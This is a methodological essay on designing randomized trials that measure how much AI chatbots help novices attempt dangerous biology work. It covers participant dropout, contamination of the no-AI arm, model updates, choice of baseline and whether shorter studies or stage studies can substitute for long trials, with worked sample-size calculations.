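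Researchers should therefore publish the intention-to-treat result first, then the extreme bounds, and then estimates that rely on weighting or Lee's assumption. If the results differ a lot, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions.

### When one member of a team leaves

Losses accumulate faster in teams. If each person has an 84% chance of staying for eight weeks, and their decisions are independent, a team of three has a 59% chance of staying complete. Over 24 weeks, that chance falls to about 20%. The true figure could be higher or lower, because teammates might keep one another going or one departure might lead to another.

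*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily even a one-day team project can be disrupted. The study covered 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap, all with access to Microsoft Copilot. Half of the pairs could work as they liked, and the other half had to meet by video and have Copilot draft a plan from their conversation. In the first group, 4.1% of pairs produced no document, compared with 26.8% in the second, where 77 people could not meet their partner as planned.

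The two groups worked at different times of day, so the meeting rule may not explain the whole gap. But leaving out the pairs that produced no document would have hidden a large part of the result, so Farach and colleagues also analysed, as a separate outcome, whether each pair produced one.

A team that loses a member should stay in the analysis, in its original arm, as long as anyone on it is still working. It is harder to decide whether to replace the missing person. A replacement keeps the mix of skills the same, which makes sense if the trial is meant to test complete teams. But AI might help most when a team's only biologist leaves, by taking over some of that person's role. Replacing the biologist would hide this benefit, and a small group of attackers might not have a replacement.

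In a trial about attackers, I would not replace missing team members, and I would have the researchers write that rule down before the first session. They could also remove one member from every team for the same two weeks. Since that absence would not depend on whether a team had AI, comparing the two arms' progress during those weeks would show whether AI makes up for a missing specialist.

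## How can the AI and no-AI groups be kept apart for weeks?

Researchers can block AI on the devices they supply, but they can't supervise participants at home for eight weeks. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm said they had occasionally used AI. Even if a few others used it without saying so, that was probably too little use to hide a large benefit. The problem will get worse as trials get longer and people get used to having AI. For some questions, it may soon make more sense to compare two AI models than to ask anyone to work without one.

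### How AI reaches people who should be working without it

Contamination occurs when one arm of a trial is exposed to something meant only for the other. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expects more cheating in these trials than in drug trials. Anyone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial's comparison group usually can't get the drug.

A longer trial gives people assigned to work without AI more opportunities to use it. Active Site's participants spent at most 156 hours in the laboratory over 58 days, or about one hour there for every eight elsewhere. If 2% of the people in the internet-only group who have so far avoided AI start using it each week, 15% of the group will have used it after eight weeks and 38% after 24 weeks.

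Hong and colleagues tried to close most of the routes by which AI could reach the internet-only arm.

| Route | What Active Site did | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and AI answers in search engines | Blocked them on the supplied laptops and phones and on the network | AI tools the researchers didn't know about |
| Use at home | Banned AI help and any study of the subject outside sessions | Anything people did on their own devices |
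| Conversation between participants | Put the arms in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging | Talk outside the laboratory |
| Advice from strangers online | Let people read forums but not post | Old posts that someone had copied from a chatbot |
| AI-written web pages | Left ordinary websites open | Any such page that a search turned up |

It is debatable whether AI-written web pages count as contamination. They belong in the comparison if the trial is meant to measure how much a chatbot adds to today's internet, since a would-be attacker without a chatbot would find the same pages. A trial of how much AI has added overall should exclude them, though nobody could remove them all. As these pages become more common, the internet-only arm may do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the trial, depending on whether the pages are accurate.

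It is harder to stop participants from talking to each other than to block a website. Active Site recruited around Boston, partly through local universities, so some participants may have known one another, and people from both arms worked in each shift, morning and afternoon. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested staggered schedules, which could keep the arms from meeting as they arrive and leave. But if one arm always came in the morning and the other in the afternoon, any effect of the time of day would look like an effect of AI. Active Site avoided this by randomising people within each shift.

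Another option is to randomise whole groups, such as all the participants at one university, so that friends end up in the same arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this approach, called cluster randomisation, where AI help would otherwise spread between participants. It requires a larger sample, because people in the same group tend to have similar results and so provide less independent information. The sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar its members' results are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.05, a trial needs 45% more people. The larger sample is worthwhile only if much of the AI help reaching the no-AI group would come through conversation with other participants, since randomising groups doesn't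 stop someone from using a chatbot alone at home.

### How reliable is the figure of four in 76?

The four people who reported using AI said they had used it in no more than a quarter of sessions. Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions.

The figure comes from an exit survey, so it depends on participants' honesty. Using AI broke rules they had agreed to, and some may have worried about losing their completion bonus. Another seven people in the arm have no recorded answer to the question. If all seven had used AI, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%.

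At least two people in the AI arm never used the AI tools, so at most 97% of that arm did. Even if 11 people in the no-AI arm (14%) had used AI and received as much help as those with official access, the trial would still have measured about 83% of AI's true effect. Correcting for this would raise the estimated benefit in cell culture from 13.6 percentage points to about 16.

Contamination could have mattered more for the primary endpoint, because only five people in the internet-only arm completed the core tasks. When success is this rare, the effect of contamination depends more on who used AI than on how many people did. If two of the five had secretly relied on AI and would have failed without it, the arm's success rate without AI would have been 3.9% instead of 6.6%, and the AI arm would have been slightly ahead. There is no evidence that this happened, and the difference would still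 have been far too small to distinguish from luck.

Interviewees' ideas for detecting and discouraging secret AI use included monitoring the comparison arm and offering an amnesty after the trial, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. An amnesty seems well worth trying, since it requires almost no resources and removes one reason to lie. It would work best if researchers promised from the start that nobody would lose pay for an honest answer.

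Active Site's records might allow another check. The AI models often recommended wrong materials for DNA assembly. If particular mistakes were common in the AI arm and hard to make from a textbook or website, finding them in the internet-only arm would suggest that someone there had asked a chatbot. This might show whether four was a serious undercount, though it couldn't prove that a given person cheated.

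Some interviewees also suggested removing people who break the rules, but this creates the same problem as analysing only those who attended. People may turn to AI because they are stuck, and removing them would then leave the internet-only arm stronger than it was at random assignment. The main analysis should keep them in, with a second analysis run without them.

### How contamination dilutes the result

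Suppose 95% of the AI arm uses AI and 20% of the internet-only arm does too. The arms then differ in AI use by 75 percentage points instead of 100, so the trial measures about 75% of the true effect:

measured difference = (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the other arm) × true effect

If AI raises success by 12 points among the people who use it, the difference measured in the trial will be about nine points, or three-quarters of that. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.75², or about 1.8.

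This calculation assumes that AI helps users equally in both arms, and that assignment affects success only by changing who uses AI. Either assumption could be wrong. Someone who checks a chatbot once a week at home probably gets less help than someone who has it open at the bench, which would make the dilution smaller. But for some problems, such as which pieces of DNA to join, one answer can be enough. Dilution would be greater if the people who cheated were the ones AI could help most.

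The table shows how quickly the required sample size rises as more of the no-AI arm uses AI. It assumes that 95% of the AI arm uses AI, and that 75 people per arm would be enough if the arms were perfectly separate.

| Internet-only arm using AI | Share of true effect measured | Growth in sample | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 1.1 times | 83 |
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times | 93 |
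| 20% | 75% | 1.8 times | 133 |
| 50% | 45% | 4.9 times | 370 |
| 80% | 15% | 44 times | 3,300 |

Contamination increases the required sample size slightly faster when success is rare, because it also raises the success rate in the no-AI arm and makes that rate more variable. With perfect separation, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 21.6% takes about 90 people per arm. If 95% of the AI arm and 20% of the no-AI arm use AI, the expected success rates become 20.9% and 9.6%, and the trial needs about 170 people per arm, or 1.9 times as many.

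If randomising groups of ten cut contamination from 20% to 5%, the sample would need to grow by a factor of 1.2 for the remaining contamination and 1.45 for the grouping (with ρ at 0.05), or about 1.8 in total. Randomising individuals and accepting 20% contamination would require the same increase, so groups of ten would be worthwhile only if they prevented more contamination than in this example or if ρ were below 0.05.

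Researchers can try to correct for the dilution by dividing the measured difference in outcomes by the difference in AI use between the arms, as the Copilot trial did to estimate the time saved by regular users. But they need to know how much each arm actually used AI. If 95% of the AI arm and 20% of the internet-only arm used it, but only 5% of the internet-only arm admitted it, a measured difference of 9 points would lead to an estimate of 10 instead of the correct 12.

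### What to do when a new model comes out

The two models added during Active Site's trial arrived late, so the AI arm had GPT-5 for at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for five. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture before GPT-5 arrived, but the RNA measurement task opened in session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions. The results for the two tasks therefore reflect help from different sets of models.

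Researchers can handle a new release in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Approach | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | How much does this model help? | Better models may be available by the time the trial ends |
| Allow updates | How much did access to the latest AI help during these weeks? | Nobody can tell which model made the difference |
| Compare periods | Did AI help more after the new model arrived? | The participants had also gained experience and moved on to other tasks |

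A company deciding whether to release a particular model needs a trial that keeps that model fixed throughout. A trial that allows model updates is more useful to a government estimating the risk from would-be attackers, since attackers can also switch to better models. Active Site allowed updates, which suited this broader question.

Researchers need the developer's cooperation to keep a model unchanged during a trial. Paskov and colleagues report that changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or connected tools, often unannounced, can alter an AI system's behaviour. Their interviewees want developers to guarantee a fixed version throughout a study, label versions clearly and provide access to saved copies through secure systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise recommends fixing the version. Researchers could also ask the system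 the same questions every week to detect large unannounced changes.

If researchers allow model updates, everyone in the AI arm should get them on the same day. Companies sometimes release a model to some customers first. If only part of the arm has the new model, and the researchers don't know which part, the trial no longer has a clearly defined treatment.

Comparing the periods before and after a model upgrade can mislead. Suppose the older model helps people of average ability finish a task by week 6, while similar people in the internet-only arm are still trying. The people left in the AI arm would then be weaker, on average, than those left in the internet-only arm, so a better model introduced in week 7 could appear to help less than the old one.

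A trial can avoid this by randomly choosing half of the AI arm to switch to the new model on the day of its release, while the other half keeps the old one. The difference between the halves would then measure what the new model added from that point. Active Site's trial would have had about 38 people in each half, so it could have reliably detected only a very large change, such as a rise in success from 40% to 72%.

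### Is "internet only" still the right comparison?

Search engines now often answer questions with AI. If a trial blocks these answers in its internet-only arm, participants there have to use an older kind of internet, which may feel strange to them. The METR developers who would not work without AI were an early example of a wider reluctance to give it up. In its February report, METR expected the selection effects from such refusals to grow as AI improved and developers came to expect more from it.

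The choice of comparison arm should depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. Comparison with an internet-only arm measures the total effect of having AI, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend on protection against biological attacks. A company about to release a model may care more about how much the model adds to those people can already use, so its comparison arm should have the best of those.

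*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many of the dangerous-capability thresholds in developers' safety policies refer to increasing what humans can do, without specifying whether those humans already have AI. Whether a trial result crosses a threshold could therefore depend on which baseline is assumed.

If each new model is compared only with the last one, a series of small increases can add up unnoticed. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose novices have a 6.6% chance of completing a project without AI, and each of five successive models multiplies the success rate by 1.2. With the fifth model, the rate is 16.4%, about two and a half times the rate without AI. A trial of the first model against no AI would need about 6,600 people per arm to detect its effect, and trials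 comparing each later model with the one before it would also need thousands. A trial of the fifth model against internet access alone would need only about 180 per arm.

That is a strong argument for keeping an internet-only arm in at least some trials, even if it becomes unrealistic. Such an arm should remain feasible for a while in trials of laboratory work by novices, because people new to the work aren't used to doing it with AI. One compromise is to have three arms: internet access alone, an established model and a new model. With 75 people in each, this would need 225 participants instead of the 150 needed for two arms.

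Researchers who couldn't recruit people to work without AI might compare their results with Active Site's internet-only arm, but they would lose the benefit of random assignment, because their participants could differ from that arm's Boston students in the summer of 2025. The old baseline is also imprecise, since five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 15%.

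### METR's comparison of an older and a newer model

In the pilot that METR published in November 2026, everyone had AI, and people with Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person spent eight active hours trying to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model additional training. METR published the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

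This design should avoid most of the refusals and held-back tasks that weakened METR's follow-up trial with software developers, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Working 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 is consistent with very different gains over working alone. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 might make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes them take 20% longer, as AI did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 would make them only 1.5 times as fast.

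It also describes the person and the model working together, so a model that did nearly all the work itself could produce the same speed-up as one that made its user much more capable. For misuse, the difference may not matter when the whole project is on a computer, but it matters a great deal when someone has to carry out the work by hand.

Eight active hours of work are also weak evidence about a project lasting months. A programmer can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster, but someone growing cells has to wait for them to grow, whichever AI model they use. METR counted human working time, so even on its own task, fewer active hours doesn't necessarily mean the project finished in fewer days.

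A biology trial could use the same design for eight weeks. It would still have to keep the groups apart, because people assigned to the older model could use the newer one at home. They would have less reason to do so than people with no AI at all, but if some did, a small difference between the two models would be easier to miss.

### What participants expect from AI

Participants in an AI trial know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations can affect the result. Someone with AI might feel confident and try harder, or trust its answers and stop thinking for themselves. Someone without it might get discouraged, or work harder to prove that they don't need it.

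Paskov and colleagues say researchers have to decide whether such effects distort the result or are part of what AI does. For misuse trials, the answer differs between the arms. A real attacker with a chatbot also knows they have it, and if knowing this makes them bold enough to attempt a difficult project, the added confidence is part of the danger. Participants in the internet-only arm may be discouraged because others in the trial got something better, but a real attacker without AI has not been assigned to the worse group in a trial. If this discouragement makes participants work less, the trial will overstate how much AI helps.

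There is little sign that this happened in Active Site's trial, where attendance and reported effort were similar in the two arms. Hong and colleagues had also excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which probably kept out some of the people most likely to resent working without AI. METR's first trial with developers showed that high expectations don't guarantee good results.

Researchers can limit these effects without hiding who has AI. On the first day, they can ask participants how much they expect AI to matter, then check whether the answers predict effort or dropout in each group. They can also promise the comparison group free access to the AI after the last session, or give it something useful during the trial, as the Kenyan trial did with its business guide.

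It is easier to keep participants from knowing which arm they are in when a trial compares two models, because researchers can put both behind the same plain interface. Experienced users might recognise a model from its style, but novices would find that harder. Keeping assessors from knowing who is in which arm, as Active Site did, prevents biased scoring but doesn't remove the effect of participants' own expectations.

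### What should researchers report?

Companies have less guidance on reporting human trials than on reporting other tests. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the STREAM reporting standard explicitly excludes randomised trials and focuses on benchmarks. If so, a company could meet the standard without revealing whether its comparison group used AI.

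The 2026 guidelines are meant to fill that gap with 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They recommend that researchers monitor AI use, keep model versions fixed, disclose what they did, share their data and materials, and have someone independent confirm the disclosures and the sharing. The final step is for others to repeat the analysis or the study. Independent checking would be particularly useful for contamination, because researchers have an interest in reporting that their groups stayed separate. An outside reviewer could examine the exit surveys and network records even if biosecurity concerns prevented their publication.

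For a new claim about AI's effects, the guidelines also recommend a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, and suggest describing evidence by its strength rather than as significant or not. With a one-sided test and 90% power, the stricter threshold requires about 1.7 times as many people. If 20% of the comparison arm also used AI, a trial that would otherwise need 75 people per arm would need about 230.

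That threshold would prevent some false alarms, but it seems too strict for deciding whether to take precautions against a biological attack. A company that waited for such strong evidence could miss a real danger, especially if contamination had made the effect look smaller. The guidelines' advice to report exact P values and confidence intervals is more useful, because it lets decision-makers judge how much evidence they need. The framework is new, and its effect on trial quality is untested.

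## Can shorter studies stand in for a long trial?

A study lasting a few days would lose fewer participants and give them less opportunity to use AI secretly. But it can replace a long trial only if its results predict how the long project would end, and there is little evidence that they do. In Active Site's eight-week trial, multiplying the success rates of the three core tasks gives completion rates far below the actual ones. The estimated rate is also higher for the AI arm than for the control arm, but the AI arm's actual completion rate was slightly lower.

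### Multiplying the results of short stages

One proposal is to split a project into stages, test each stage on a different group of people for a day or two, and multiply the success rates. Suppose a project has five stages, and 60% of people succeed at each stage without AI and 75% with it. Multiplying gives completion rates of 7.8% without AI and 23.7% with it, a risk ratio of about 3.1.

This assumes that people who pass one stage are no more likely than anyone else to pass the next. At the other extreme, if the same people succeed at every stage, 60% finish without AI and 75% with it, so the risk ratio is only 1.25. The five short studies would give the same results in both cases.

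The chance of completing a project is the chance of passing the first stage, multiplied by the chance that someone who passed it also passes the second, and so on. A study that recruits new people for each stage measures how an average person does at the second stage. In a real project, the people who get that far are usually better than average, so multiplying the averages underestimates the chance of completion.

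For example, half of a group might be strong participants who pass each stage 90% of the time, and the other half weak participants who pass 30% of the time. The average pass rate per stage is still 60%, but about 30% of the group would finish all five stages. The effect of AI then depends on whom it helps. If it raises the weak participants to 60% and doesn't help the strong ones, the average pass rate rises to 75% and the risk ratio for finishing all five stages is 1.13. If it raises the strong participants to 100% and the weak ones to 50%, the average is again 75%, but the risk ratio is 1.74.

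Handovers between stages usually have the opposite effect, making completion rarer than the stage results suggest. Researchers running a stage study can give everyone sound materials to start with, but people in a real project start each stage with whatever they made in the last one, and a fault can go unnoticed until it ruins later work. If 90% of handovers go well in both arms, the four handovers in a five-stage project cut completion by about a third, to 5.1% without AI and 15.6% with it. The risk ratio stays at 3.1. If AI helps people spot faults, so that 95% of their handovers go well, the ratio rises to 3.8. If it gives them false confidence and only 80% go well, the ratio falls to 1.9.

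Multiplying the stage estimates also compounds their uncertainty. With 50 people per arm at each of the five stages, or 500 in all, the 95% interval for the risk ratio of 3.1 would run from about 1.6 to 5.7, even if the stages were independent. A trial of the whole project would need only about 170 people to detect a rise from 7.8% to 23.7%, but each person would have to take part for much longer.

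### Does multiplication work on the eight-week trial?

The trial by Hong and colleagues allows a rough test, because the same people attempted all three core tasks. The table compares the actual completion rates with the rates expected under the two extreme assumptions. The second row shows the completion rate if as many people as possible succeeded at all three tasks, which equals the success rate on the hardest task.

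| Method | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three success rates | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Assume the greatest possible overlap | 11.8% | 15.6% | 1.3 |
| Actual completion | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The actual rates lie between the two extremes. Multiplication predicts about one finisher in the internet-only arm, but five finished. If the true rate were 1.2%, five or more would finish in only about one in 400 trials.

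Part of this overlap comes from the trial's rules, which required participants to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. DNA assembly had no such link to the other two tasks, but people who produced the virus were still more likely to succeed at it. In the internet-only arm, five of the nine people who produced the virus also assembled the DNA (56%), compared with 18% of the whole arm. In the AI arm, four of the 14 who produced the virus did so (29%), compared with 16% of the whole arm.

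Neither method predicts that the AI arm would have the lower completion rate. It did because success at the different tasks overlapped less in that arm, but with only nine finishers in total, luck could easily explain the difference. The trial is therefore better evidence that multiplication mispredicts completion rates than that it mispredicts the effect of AI.

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues did assume that success at cell culture and success at virus production were moderately correlated. Multiplying their assumed success rates for each task gives 13% without AI and 31% with it, and the correlation raised these to 18.8% and 40.4%. Their larger mistake was to overestimate the success rates for individual tasks, especially DNA assembly.

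Stage studies could be more useful if they also measured how each stage affects the next. Researchers could randomly assign half of the people who pass one stage to continue with what they made, and give the other half fresh materials. The difference between the two groups' results at the next stage would show how much flaws in the earlier work matter. Comparing the group given fresh materials to newcomers would show how much people who pass a stage differ from everyone else, although some of that difference would come from practice in the earlier stage.

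### Why did a computer-based study find much more uplift?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found that AI raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16). In the eight-week trial, the best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the data were also consistent with no increase.

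Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks, and people with AI did better on seven. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Time limit | Average score without AI | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on working with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| The coding task with the largest gain | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
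| Six-part virology task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. For example, the experts averaged 22.2% on the virology questions. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so the comparison favors the novices.

The six-part task was the longest and most like a project, and the only one on which AI did not help. This is weak evidence that AI's advantage disappears when work gets longer and its parts depend on one another. Only about 15 people did the task, and both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, so neither had to search for it. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

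The study differs from the laboratory trial in at least four ways, so the gap in uplift can't be put down to duration alone.

The type of task probably matters most. About 80% of the participants with AI asked a model for direct answers to key questions. Someone who copies a correct answer scores as well as someone who understands it, but copying an answer isn't enough to grow healthy cells in a dish.

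Scoring also makes the gap look larger. Measured as a ratio of success rates, the computer-based gain is about 3.4 rather than 4.16. Many questions required participants to pick every correct statement from a list, so a nearly correct answer could score zero. This helps explain why accuracy without AI was so low, which made a large ratio possible.

Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although only 11% of the Scale AI and SecureBio participants used Opus 4. The laboratory participants later received newer models, and their models had no safety classifiers, so any effect of these differences should have favoured the laboratory trial.

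The fourth difference is duration. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess every 30 minutes. On most sets of tasks, scores rose over time with AI and barely changed without it, so the AI group's lead grew over a few hours instead of shrinking as the comparison group caught up. But people answering written questions may never find out that they are wrong, whereas people doing lab work know that something has to change when their cells die. Weeks of such feedback could help a comparison group in a way that extra hours on a written question do not.

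Unlike most of the laboratory participants, the ten people who answered all the written and multiple-choice questions had no science background. Much of the result depends on how those ten used AI.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes from the two studies that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The overall results fit that conclusion, but the results for individual tasks in the laboratory trial do not. AI seemed to help more with cell culture than with DNA assembly, even though DNA assembly involved the most computer work.

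The commentary also describes a case in which a computer-based study might be a better guide than a laboratory trial with novices. A novice could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, so the novice's poor hands-on skills would matter much less. But a test of written answers would not show whether the design worked, or whether the laboratory would agree to run it. The commentary calls for a controlled study of the whole process, from the AI-assisted design to the physical result.

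### When is a short measure a valid substitute?

A short measure is a valid substitute for a long trial if AI's effect on the measure predicts its effect on the long project. Researchers can check this only in trials that record both the short measure and the project's outcome.

An early test can predict which people will finish a project and still give a poor estimate of how much AI helps them finish. Suppose that without AI, 50 of 100 people pass the test and 25 of them finish. With AI, 70 of another 100 pass and 28 finish. Nobody in either group finishes without passing, so the test predicts individual success fairly well. But AI raises the pass rate by 40% and the completion rate by only 12%, so a company that relied on the test would greatly overestimate the danger.

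Something similar happened with the warm-up task in the eight-week trial. Half of the AI arm had passed it within about two days, compared with three days for the internet-only arm. By the end of the trial, 82% of the AI arm and 78% of the internet-only arm had passed. A study that stopped on the third day would have found a much larger benefit than one that ran for eight weeks. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, by contrast, stopping after the first half hour would often have understated the final gap, so researchers can't apply a single correction to all short results.

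None of the biology trials described so far shows that a shorter study can stand in for a project lasting weeks or months. RAND's seven-week exercise graded only the finished plans. Active Site recorded both early steps and completion, and the AI arm led on the early steps. But with one trial and only nine finishers, we can't tell whether that lead was misleading or whether AI also helped people finish and chance hid the benefit.

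To validate a short measure, researchers would need several long trials, preferably with different models and kinds of participants. They could publish a prediction based on the short measure before each trial ended, then compare it with the result. The long trials would also have to be large enough to estimate completion well, so validation would be expensive.

A short test could also become less predictive as AI improves. In 2025, choosing a workable plan for DNA assembly was an obstacle, so a short test of planning might have predicted who would succeed. If newer models give nearly everyone a good plan, success will depend more on what people do at the bench, and the planning test will no longer predict much.

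### Replaying questions and testing AI alone

Researchers can replay the questions that participants asked in an old trial on a newer model, instead of recruiting new people for every model. This is a good way to find mistakes that the newer model no longer makes, as the transcript study of the eight-week trial suggests. But only the first question in a conversation can be replayed cleanly, because later questions responded to the old model's answers and might make no sense after better ones. Replaying also can't show whether the person would have understood the new advice, trusted it or carried it out properly. The internet-only arm has no AI conversations to replay, so this method measures the quality of the answers rather than uplift.

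Another option is to test AI agents working alone. For work done entirely on a computer, this may be more relevant than a human trial, because an attacker could leave the work to the agent. It is less useful for predicting what a person and an AI will achieve together. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models alone scored 49% on a set of molecular biology questions, and novices using them scored 25%. On the human pathogen questions, both scored about 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have helped them, but the results still give no simple way to convert a model's score into that of a person using it.

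An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that agents could take part in pilot studies. The agents could quickly reveal unintended shortcuts or confusing instructions in a task, which would be valuable before an eight-week trial. Paskov and colleagues recommend using agents to complement human participants, not replace them. An agent playing a novice may not get tired, give up or misunderstand advice as a real novice would, and it can't show how well the novice would handle cells.

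### Learning from phased releases

Companies often release a product to some customers before others. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers could use these delays to compare people who already have an AI system with people still waiting for it. If the company chooses the order at random, the comparison is a true experiment. If it releases the system by region or to fit its computing capacity, the comparison can still be informative, as long as the order is unrelated to how well people would have done without the system.

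This approach is cheap and can follow real users for months, including professionals who would be hard to recruit. For example, it could show whether early access helps working biologists finish legitimate projects sooner.

Comparing people who get a new model early with people who have to wait works much less well for studying misuse. Researchers can't observe enough people attempting biological attacks to compare the two groups, and even if they could, they would not wait for attacks to happen. They would have to study legitimate work instead, without controlling which projects people chose or how hard those projects were. People waiting for the new model could also use a competitor's. Above all, some users would already have the model before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

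### Trials every six months, or all year round

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes that researchers run detailed trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would keep using quick tests for each new model, and the trials would show whether those tests were reliable. This is the most promising of these options because it would gradually produce the evidence needed to validate a short measure. But at two trials a year, ten comparisons would take five years, and the models would change greatly in that time.

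Results would also arrive late. Active Site published about 34 weeks after its trial began. At that pace, with a new trial every 26 weeks, there would be no result for 60 weeks on a model released just too late for one trial. Halving the time between the last session and publication would still mean a delay of 47 weeks.

Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting new participants and observe them as new models came out. This would avoid long gaps between trials and give an experienced team steady work.

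The drawback is that each model would have few participants. Suppose 20 people start every month, half of them with AI. If a model is the newest for three months, it would have 30 people in each arm. If 6.6% succeed without AI, the trial could reliably detect a rise only if the success rate reached about 36%. Comparing the AI arm with all 120 people who joined the internet-only arm that year would lower that threshold only to about 33%, and would mix summer students with people recruited at other times. Later participants might also hear about the tasks from earlier ones, so the researchers would need several equally difficult versions.

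With both kinds of trial, a model may be in use before the trial's results are known. Righetti accepts this for releases that a company can at least partly reverse. A company that runs the model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But he says the proposal does not work if a release cannot be reversed, if the stakes are too high or if the next trial is too far away.

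Open-weight models are the clearest example of a release that developers can't reverse. Developers publish the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. If a trial reveals a danger six months later, developers can't recall those copies. The evidence therefore has to come before release, either from a trial of the model itself or from an earlier trial of a similarly capable closed model. Using the earlier trial would save time, but it could underestimate the risk if people later improved the open model with extra training in biology.
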